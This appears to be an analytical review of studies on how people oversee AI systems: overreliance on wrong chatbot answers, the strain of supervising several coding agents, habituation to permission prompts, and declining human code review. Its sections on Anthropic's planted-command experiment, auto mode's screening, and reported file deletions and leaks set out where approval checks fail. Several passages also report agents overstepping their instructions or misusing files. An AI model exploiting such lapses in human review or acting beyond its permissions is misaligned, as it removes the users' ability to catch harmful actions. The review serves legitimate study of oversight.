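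In the second study, the model gave 18 people some wrong instructions. People who trusted it more followed more of the wrong instructions, and their eye movements suggested that they checked less. Participants' trust fell after the early errors and then levelled off. With so few people, these correlations are only suggestive. A busy person may also still follow a model they trust less.

### Capacity or motivation?

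People may accept wrong answers because they lack the time or ability to check them, or because they see little reason to. Study 3 by Shaw and Nave suggests that motivation matters a lot. About half of the 450 people recruited online received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

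Pay and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also followed slightly more of the right answers. The table shows sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from the follow rates in all three studies. Higher values of c mean a greater readiness to accept answers.

| Study and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ | c |
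|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Study 2, no limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With pay and feedback, people became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only slightly less ready to accept answers in general. If they had simply become suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more right answers too. The deadline seems to have had the opposite effect on sensitivity, much as it did for readers of headlines in the experiment by Sultan and colleagues. It didn't make people readier to accept answers. (These values come from group averages, and unfinished puzzles could account for the lower c under the deadline.)

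Most people in Study 3 could evidently have rejected more wrong answers than they normally did. But even with pay and feedback, they followed more than half of the wrong answers, so a lack of motivation was not the only problem. We also can't tell from the study whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. People learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes and that the obvious answer is often wrong, which would help even those who didn't care about the money.

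Differences between people also suggest that both capacity and motivation matter. In the combined analysis, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. People who trusted AI more were less likely to do so.

Marcoccia and colleagues offered money, and the procedure they describe includes no feedback. In three of their experiments, some people gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The effects on people with access to the assistant were fairly small:

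| Experiment | Declined to answer, without → with money at stake | Answered correctly, without → with money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (money mentioned once) | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Study 3 (reminder with every question) | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Study 4 (reminders, and the AI's answer appeared automatically) | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

The researchers predicted that the assistant would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no reliable sign of this in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, for example, money raised the rate of declining by nine points among people without the assistant and by six among people with it. When money was at stake, people also requested the assistant's answer less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

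Under these rules, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above one half. In Study 2, people with the assistant and money at stake got 17% of the questions right and about 81% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without the assistant. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, and anyone with a real 73.5% chance of being right should answer, so they probably weren't being careless with their money.

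Money probably had less effect here because people couldn't work out the answers. Thinking harder may help someone find the right price in the bat-and-ball problem, but not the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen. The most they can do is recognise that the assistant might not know either, or look for another source. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did either. The amounts were also small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

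Higher stakes may increase reliance on wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to reject fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, though this was a trend and not a firm result. One plausible explanation is that people who are unsure of their own judgement see the AI as the safer choice when a mistake would be serious. Taking longer is therefore a poor measure of critical thinking, since people can spend the extra time convincing themselves that the AI is right.

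Another approach is to use prompts that make people think before they can proceed, which designers call cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One prompt asked people to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another asked what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. Some people saw both prompts, and a control group saw neither.

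In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who saw the prompt about assumptions missed fewer errors than people who saw the "what if" prompt, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The prompt about assumptions may therefore have helped a little, or the "what if" prompt may have done some harm. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the prompt about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load, but their evidence on overreliance is weaker than that suggests. People nevertheless thought the "what if" prompt was more helpful, so their opinions are not a good guide to what works.

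A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. In this analysis, the prompt about assumptions was associated with *less* accurate reviews than no prompt. But people also appeared more accurate on the tasks with errors, although the raw results show they were less accurate. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally treated inaccurate reviews as accurate, which would mean the prompt about assumptions improved accuracy. Until somebody checks this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

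Motivation therefore seems to matter most when people have a practical way to check the answer. It is less clear whether it still helps when they are busy, because none of these experiments combined pay or feedback with a deadline or a second task. If paying people helped just as much when they were busy, lack of motivation would be most of the problem. If it stopped helping, busy people would need more time or fewer answers to check, and telling them to be careful would achieve little.

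### How the studies compare

The table lists the studies by the kind of load or incentive they examined. Only the drone study gave people several tasks at once and varied how busy they were, and it did not use an assistant that answers questions in writing.

| Load or incentive | Study | Comparison | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | 30 seconds or no limit | Following wrong answers | No reliable change |
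| Deadline | Shaw and Nave, combined analysis | Same | Following wrong answers, compared with correcting them | Up, mainly because fewer people found the right answer |
| Deadline | *Stuck on Suggestions* | Time limit or none | Weight given to AI advice | Up |
| Deadline | *Stuck on Suggestions* | Same | Switching from a correct judgement to a wrong one | No more frequent, but larger errors |
| Hard decisions | Zhang and colleagues | High or low load, measured from brain activity | Overreliance | Up strongly |
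| Several tasks at once | Alami and colleagues | Low, medium or high workload | Reliance on the AI and checking of alerts | Reliance up, checking down |
| Workload as people reported it | Rejc, first study | Correlation only | Trust in AI | Lower with higher workload |
| Pay and feedback | Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Both or neither | Rejecting wrong answers | Up strongly |
| Gains and losses of money | Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2–4 | Money at stake or not | Declining to answer and answering correctly | Both up slightly, though the rise in declining was not reliable in Study 2 |
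| Higher stakes | *Raising the Stakes* | Higher or lower stakes | Overreliance | Tended to go up |
| Prompts to think | Ghosh and colleagues | Two prompts, both together or none | Overreliance | No reliable difference from no prompt |

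## Does working with AI agents divide attention?

Supervising several AI agents at once divides people's attention, and those who work this way readily describe the strain. An agent often runs for a minute or more before it needs anything, so users are tempted to start something else, such as another agent. An experiment with students reading code found that even a single chat assistant can leave people with less attention to spare. But some agents now work for hours on their own, and their users can spend that time on one other task or resting. These studies measured workload, switching and the quality of work, but did not test whether people accepted more false claims.

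### An hour with three agents

A developer who gives three tasks to three different agents first has to divide the work so that the agents don't edit the same files, and decide what information to give each one. This takes hard thinking, but nothing interrupts it. Of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 split up their code or tasks to keep agents from editing the same files. One had found that sorting out overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

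Then she waits. No agent needs her input yet, but any of them could stop at any moment, so she has to monitor them while doing anything else. Ten of the 14 developers arranged their windows so that they could check every session at a glance, but they still often missed updates when they briefly turned away.

A person running several agents may be writing an email when one of them asks whether to skip a faulty record. The agent does nothing until she replies, which puts her under some time pressure. One developer described such delays as "wasting my agent's time". Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but they were also what the developers missed most consistently.

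To answer, she has to remember what she asked this agent to do while keeping the half-written email in mind, and returning to the email then takes some effort. This loads her memory more directly than remembering five digits did for the people judging headlines. The digits were unrelated to the headlines, but she needs to remember the task to answer the agent properly.

If each agent needs her input once every ten minutes, she gets 18 requests in the hour. They come every three minutes and 20 seconds on average, and some will arrive together.

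Towards the end of the hour, she has results to review. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that one task for its coding agent produces about 3,200 words, which would take 13 minutes to read at an ordinary 238 words a minute. If each of her agents finishes two such tasks, reading everything would take 80 minutes. Much of it won't need reading, but she has to decide which parts do, after most of an hour of switching between tasks.

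### What people do while they wait

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Participants found the waits hard to plan around because an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, but they mostly found the running account of its reasoning hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. One participant, who could not evaluate what the agent was doing, said "I basically trust it", which suggests that her lack of expertise mattered more than any distraction.

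The researchers then had 16 people use an agent to make short videos or small web tools. The median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, where they answered a manager's questions, read email or shopped for a gift. The 35% excludes time in other programs, and one person stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone. Two people, though, used another tab to work on the same task, such as by thinking of a name for the restaurant in their video.

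In another condition, the same people had a side chat that could answer questions about the agent's unfinished work. They left the tab during only 7 of 63 waits and felt their attention was less fragmented. But they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the side chat's suggestions related to the main conversation. A person who looks undistracted may therefore still have little attention to spare.

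### Running more agents with less tracking

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several AI sessions at once, 49% running one and 6% without AI. Most ran two to four at a time. Each developer's maximum was usually between three and eight, although one sometimes sent small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. These figures don't show what most developers do, because the researchers had looked for people with extensive experience of parallel sessions, and half of those interviewed were research interns.

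They usually started another session because they were waiting for the first one. This can easily fill all the time that agents save. A developer who sometimes ran five or six sessions at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

ParallelPilot, the supervision tool that Long and colleagues built, plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. The researchers tested it with 16 other developers. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small coding tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks without it.

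| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically reliable. The developers ran more agents with less tracking effort, so much of the strain of parallel work seems to come from scattered windows and missing signals, which better software can fix. But some of the gain may have come from advice, because the developers watched a short video about supervising agents before they used the tool. Of the eight developers who started with the tool, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it.

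The tool helped developers notice when an agent needed them, but it did not reliably make them feel more successful at redirecting the agent. Nine of the 16 thought the output was equally easy to verify with and without the tool. Some also felt less familiar with the code when they used the tool. Without it, they had to work out what an agent had been doing each time they returned to it, which refreshed their memory of the work. One developer described losing this as "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

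Some of the effort the tool removed had therefore been useful. The experiment did not require anyone to review code, so it's hard to know how much this matters for catching errors. The short sessions may also have made it unusually easy to remember what each agent was doing.

### Measuring load with a vibrating motor

The ratings of tracking effort depend on people noticing and remembering how hard they worked. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used a more direct method, developed largely to study distracted drivers. A small motor on the person's shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button attached to a finger or thumb as soon as they feel it. This is so easy that people nearly always respond, but they respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. The button task is used to measure mental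 load, whereas most of the earlier experiments used a second task to increase it.

Twenty computer science students read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines each. For three of the programs, they could ask Google's Gemini questions on a second screen. After each program they took a four-question quiz, during which they could see the code but not use Gemini.

Students responded to the vibrations 11.2% more slowly on the tasks with AI. The difference was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz. They also missed about 7% of the vibrations with AI and 3% without it. Their quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, but the questions were too easy to reveal a modest benefit or harm from AI.

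White and colleagues think the assistant gave students a second task. Besides understanding the code, they had to write questions, read the replies and compare them with the program. The physical work of using two screens could partly explain the slower responses, although the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing. It can't explain the difference during the quiz, when nobody was using the assistant. The students may have understood the code less well after reading it with AI and had to catch up while answering.

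Despite the paper's title, the students' ratings of workload and difficulty were not reliably lower or higher with AI. White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra load. This is plausible, but the students rated each task only after the quiz, and the workload questionnaire averages several things, including effort and frustration. If an assistant made a task less frustrating but more effortful, the average could stay the same.

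However, the researchers analysed 8,048 responses to the vibrations but had only about 120 sets of ratings (20 students and six tasks), so they could easily have missed a small rise in perceived effort. The experiment gives good reason not to treat a low rating as proof of low load, but it's weaker evidence that people can't feel the load at all.

A higher load isn't necessarily bad either, so an employer who saw only the load measurements might worry about the wrong people. Some students were slower because they were checking the assistant's explanation against the code, as a careful reader should. About a quarter mostly read the explanations instead of the code, which may well have been easier. The medical students who missed dangerous prescriptions had likewise been under less load than those who caught them.

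### A long job with one assistant

People can also lose their place in a single conversation. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 finance professionals up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with help from GPT-4o. Each person exchanged about 35 messages with the assistant on average, and its replies averaged 404 words. Reading them would take roughly an hour, so the volume alone was manageable.

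The researchers estimated users' mental load from the transcripts rather than measuring it directly. They broke the valuation into small parts and estimated how demanding each one was. They also scored how well the assistant's replies matched the parts the user was asking about. They counted a poor match as avoidable load because the user would need effort to relate the reply to the work. Experts then graded each part of the final reports.

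Avoidable load had the strongest association with poor work. An increase of one standard deviation in avoidable load was associated with a grade about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.15 points lower for the same increase in task difficulty. The most damaging pattern seemed to be the assistant raising parts of the job the user hadn't asked about. This resembles an interruption, except that the distraction is in the answer the person is trying to read. The association between avoidable load and poor work was nearly three times as strong for the less experienced professionals as for the others.

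This doesn't show that badly matched replies caused the poor work. Someone who doesn't understand a valuation may ask muddled questions, get muddled answers and write a weak report. Muddled questions tended to follow the same user's earlier muddled questions but did not reliably follow the assistant's muddled replies, which gives this explanation some support.

Professionals who put more of the assistant's text into their reports tended to get higher grades, whether or not avoidable load was high. The study therefore suggests that a disorganised conversation can accompany poor work even when the AI's contributions are useful. It doesn't show whether the professionals accepted false claims, because the researchers recorded how much of the AI's text was used but didn't check whether that text was accurate.

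### Fatigue in ordinary jobs

The experiments lasted an hour or two at most, and the valuation up to ten hours, so they provide little evidence about months of working with AI. Surveys cover ordinary jobs but rely on self-reports. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Those whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Respondents reported productivity gains with up to three AI tools but much lower productivity with four or more.

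These are correlations, and people with demanding jobs may have more AI tools and more output to oversee. Severe fatigue also seems to affect a minority of users. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had ever experienced the mental fatigue that the researchers called "brain fry". (This figure is separate from the 14% rise in effort.) Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

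The problem extends beyond programmers. CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use* reports that "brain fry" was most common in marketing, followed by human resources, with software development fourth. Workers who used AI for routine tasks had less burnout but no less mental fatigue.

A study at the University of California, Berkeley followed a 200-person technology company for eight months. According to Counts, AI did not free up employees' time. They worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. The researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), observed that people kept "several active threads" going at once, such as writing code by hand while an AI wrote another version. The findings match what Long and colleagues heard in their interviews, but the study covered only one company and ended in December 2025, before many current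 agents appeared.

### Longer stretches without interruptions

Agents have also come to interrupt their users less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that has a separate program screen each action so that users no longer have to approve every command. With this setting, now the default, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions. If the developer with three agents got a request from each every 90 minutes instead of every ten, she would get two requests an hour instead of 18.

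Vorwerck's article shows that people can use agents without dividing their attention all day. One engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., slept while it worked until 5 a.m., and could then give his full attention to reviewing the three sets of code changes it had made. A manager at a healthcare company says that employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end". The article is promotional and describes satisfied customers of Anthropic's product, so it doesn't show how typical these customers are.

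Whether the load falls then depends on how people use the time. The same engineer usually has three or four sessions open and checks them when he needs to. Fewer interruptions may also mean more to review at once, since an agent working overnight for seven hours can make many decisions that nobody sees until morning. The reviewer's attention would be less divided, but the review would be longer and harder. That could be an improvement for someone with a free hour, but not for someone with a meeting in ten minutes.

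Some interruptions are useful. Another engineer in the article goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent works directly on his company's live systems. The interruptions take time, but they come when he can still prevent a serious mistake.

### Which uses resemble the experiments?

"Using AI while busy" can mean very different conditions, and the earlier experiments are a better guide to some of them than to others.

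| Use | Closest experiment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising several agents while doing other work | Watching an automated routine while flying a simulator | An agent's mistakes are rarely visible at a glance |
| Answering an agent's question in the middle of another task | Interruptions while prescribing medicines | The user may have no half-finished order on screen as a reminder |
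| Watching for AI alerts alongside other duties | Alerts in the drone simulator | Real duties last far longer |
| Reading a research summary that an agent prepared earlier | Prescribing without interruptions | The summary makes many claims, and no single reference page settles them |
| Asking a chatbot a quick question | Puzzles with a chatbot and a time limit | The user often knows less about the subject |

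Research summaries are probably the most common of these uses in which people work with an agent without dividing their attention much. Pu and colleagues note that tools for long research jobs prompt users to leave and notify them when the report is ready, so users don't need to watch and can read it at a quiet moment. The difficulty is that they then have pages of plausible prose and no memory of how the agent arrived at it. If they skim the report between two meetings, the time pressure comes from their schedule, not from the agent.

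Some non-coding work is much closer to the flight simulator. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, imagine a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons, but also has to review an AI's warnings about the boat's computer network. Some warnings would never clear, so the technician would learn to ignore the display. A real intrusion could also do the most harm when the technician is busiest. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data yet.

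The experiments on belief are the hardest to match to these uses, because an agent's notification would seldom arrive just as the user learns that a claim is false. Someone who reads one agent's report while monitoring two other windows is more like the people who read crime reports while watching for a digit, but those experiments gave conflicting results.

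## Do people approve more of what AI agents produce as the volume grows?

People seem to check each item less carefully when AI agents give them more to approve, but it is not clear that the volume is the cause. In the largest experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They caught even fewer after many requests, though the testers who saw that many may have been less careful from the start. Experienced code reviewers approve more of what agents write, either because they have stopped looking closely or because they have learned the work is good. At one company whose developers doubled their output, human review became less thorough, with no visible drop in quality.

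### One dangerous command among many

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code usually needed users' permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared human approval with auto mode's automated screening of actions.

A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

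143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and that share did not fall in longer sessions, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed.

Most testers missed the command even when it came early, so a large number of requests can't be the main reason they missed it. At most, it explains the fall from 17% to 5%. That fall looks like habituation, a declining response to a prompt or warning after many repetitions. Researchers have found habituation to computer security warnings too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues in which people habituated less to warnings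 that kept changing their appearance.

However, Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment could not compare the same person's responses early and late in a session. This matters because some testers may not have reached 50 requests, and those who approved requests without reading them would have reached that number fastest.

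Suppose half of the testers read the requests and catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click through and catch 5%. Together they catch 17% early on. If only those who click through reach 50 requests, the catch rate at that point is 5%, although nobody has become less careful. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same number of requests and placing the dangerous one at random. Even then, people who saw it late would have been working for longer and might be tired.

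The testers also had little to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nobody would let them destroy anything that mattered. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own code would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they don't explain why testers caught less later on.

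Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, and it sells a product that is more useful when people can leave it running. The program may also catch clearly dangerous commands more easily than the mistakes agents usually make. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the program missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and warned against replacing careful human review with auto mode for critical systems.

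This conflict of interest casts more doubt on the comparison with auto mode than on the finding that people miss dangerous commands, because in reporting that finding Anthropic admitted that its own previous safeguard worked badly. Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them behave safely, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks. The finding about people also needs independent confirmation, ideally from a study that reports how many requests each person saw.

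### When dangerous requests are common

People have caught far more in two tests where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, making 409,000 decisions in total.

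| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Decisions per session | Bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | One per session | Varied, more than 50 for some testers | 13.6% |
| Browser game | About 34% | About 10 | About 66% |
| Yan, people who decided on every action | 39% | 18 | 59.6% |

Players caught 88% of the game's obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. This suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised a dangerous command if they had been looking for one. The players knew they were supposed to find threats, whereas the testers had no particular reason to expect any, and real users are more like the testers in this respect. But the three tests also had different participants and differently worded requests, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how common the bad requests were.

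In the game, players missed more threats towards the end of a session. The developer compared players who had completed similar numbers of commands, which reduces the distortion from some players getting further than others. However, the average session had only about ten decisions, and players were running out of time, so hurry is a better explanation than habituation.

Yan's study also includes a small test of whether fewer requests make people more careful. For 44 of the participants, an AI model had screened the actions first, so they decided on only ten instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the seven unrequested actions, while the people who decided on every action approved 40.3%. Fewer requests evidently did not make them stricter, perhaps because they assumed that the screening had already removed anything harmful. But the session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for the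 number of requests to matter.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who approves 97% might be careful and refuse all ten, along with 20 harmless requests that seem unnecessary, or might be careless and refuse 30 at random, letting through nearly all of the harmful ones.

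The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts a task. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that they examine plans more closely, which may well be true, since there are far fewer plans to read. But people can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas a command to run the tests rarely involves such a choice. The two rates could therefore differ widely even if users read everything with equal care.

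Many users respond to the volume of requests by setting the agent to ask less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

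A user who does this may still be paying attention. They are making one decision that covers many future actions, which may be sensible if the agent can't reach anything important. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that having to click every ten seconds would defeat the purpose of working faster.

Such permissions can still cause harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for example by deleting them or leaking passwords. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). Public reports can't show how often agents cause harm. But in the 80 cases nobody decided whether to allow the individual action, and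 in many of the 31, reading the request carefully would not have helped much.

Users' own accounts suggest that some become less careful. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions from Salerno and colleagues about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges.

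Saving attention for risky requests is reasonable, but it only works if people look at each request long enough to tell whether it's risky. Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that should have stood out. Either they did not look, or they were less concerned in a test environment than the people in the survey would be at work.

### Habituation or learned trust?

Reviewing code takes longer than approving a command and leaves a better record of what people did. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a proposed set of changes is called a pull request, and others can comment on it before anyone adds it to the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents and had together written 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

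The researchers divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share that approved the changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. These rates are low because most reviews only commented on the changes, without approving them or asking for new ones. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues pooled everyone's reviews and compared the earliest tenth with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, a steeper rise than in the comparison of halves, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. But they seem to have sorted the reviews by how many each person had already written. If so, the latest tenth comes only from the most prolific reviewers, just as only some of Anthropic's testers may have reached 50 requests. The comparison of halves is more trustworthy because it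 follows the same people, and it also showed a statistically reliable fall in comments.

Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% to about 39%, while the rate for human-written code from the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. The reviewers therefore hadn't simply become more lenient about all code. Only 26 people had reviewed enough of the agents' code in both periods to be compared with themselves, so these figures compare groups of reviewers rather than track individuals.

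The agents' code, or how people saw it, had therefore changed. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. The researchers argue that if people had learned from experience that the code was good, they would have approved more of it but inspected it just as thoroughly.

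This argument isn't convincing, because the number of comments depends on how many problems there are as well as on how carefully reviewers look. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have commented less and approved more without being any less careful. People who have good reason to trust an agent may also reasonably inspect its work less, depending on how useful checking is.

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that better code would make the rise in approvals rational. All four main agents received updates during 2025. People may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions.

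Some of the evidence does suggest that approval rose because the reviewers changed. People who reviewed code from more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. Improvements to a single agent could not explain that, though improvements to all three could. Approval also followed a person's experience more closely than the calendar date. But each person's experience grew as the months passed, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, it's hard to separate the two.

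The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This may reflect a growing queue rather than more time spent reading, in which case the reviewers could have been working under more pressure.

Claude Code users show a similar mix of changes. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. If they had just stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less.

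Researchers could distinguish habituation from learned trust by keeping the quality of the work constant, or by observing people after an agent makes several obvious mistakes. After the mistakes, people who had learned to trust the agent should become more careful again, whereas people who approved out of habit might not. None of these studies used either method.

Anthropic's experiment came closest, because auto mode's steady success rate suggests that the dangerous commands were as easy to recognise late in a session as early on. But after 50 harmless requests, a person has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. That might justify approving some requests unread, but not reading a clearly dangerous command and approving it, at least outside a test environment. Most of the testers who approved the dangerous command late in a session had probably not read it properly.

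Approval rates also leave out code that nobody reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) used the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues and found no recorded review for 61% of those written by agents in popular projects. People may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment. But if reviewers save time mainly by skipping reviews, a study of the reviews they write will miss most of the change in their behavior.

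### A company that doubled its output

Output can grow without getting worse, at least on the measures that companies usually record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

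| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed reviews, and approved most of the extra work without comment.

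This is probably the best evidence from ordinary work that volume reduces checking, though someone can read code carefully without commenting on it. The amount of work seems to have mattered more than whether AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and found that those labelled as written by AI were no less likely than the others to receive a human review. After the June 2025 announcement, they received about 9% more comments from people.

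*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI projects. AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to have a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. For people who ran fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30%. That share was already only about 50% for the same category of contributor in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

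He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality at the company they studied, but that they can't rule out other downsides. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code.

Reverts are a limited measure because a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Security holes can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. People who look less closely may also miss more faults. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and people find and undo all of them. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but people find and undo only half, the share of reverts is still 2%.

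The number of reverts also grew, even though the revert rate was stable. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether the bug fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. If many dealt with new ones, the stable revert rate would be much less reassuring.

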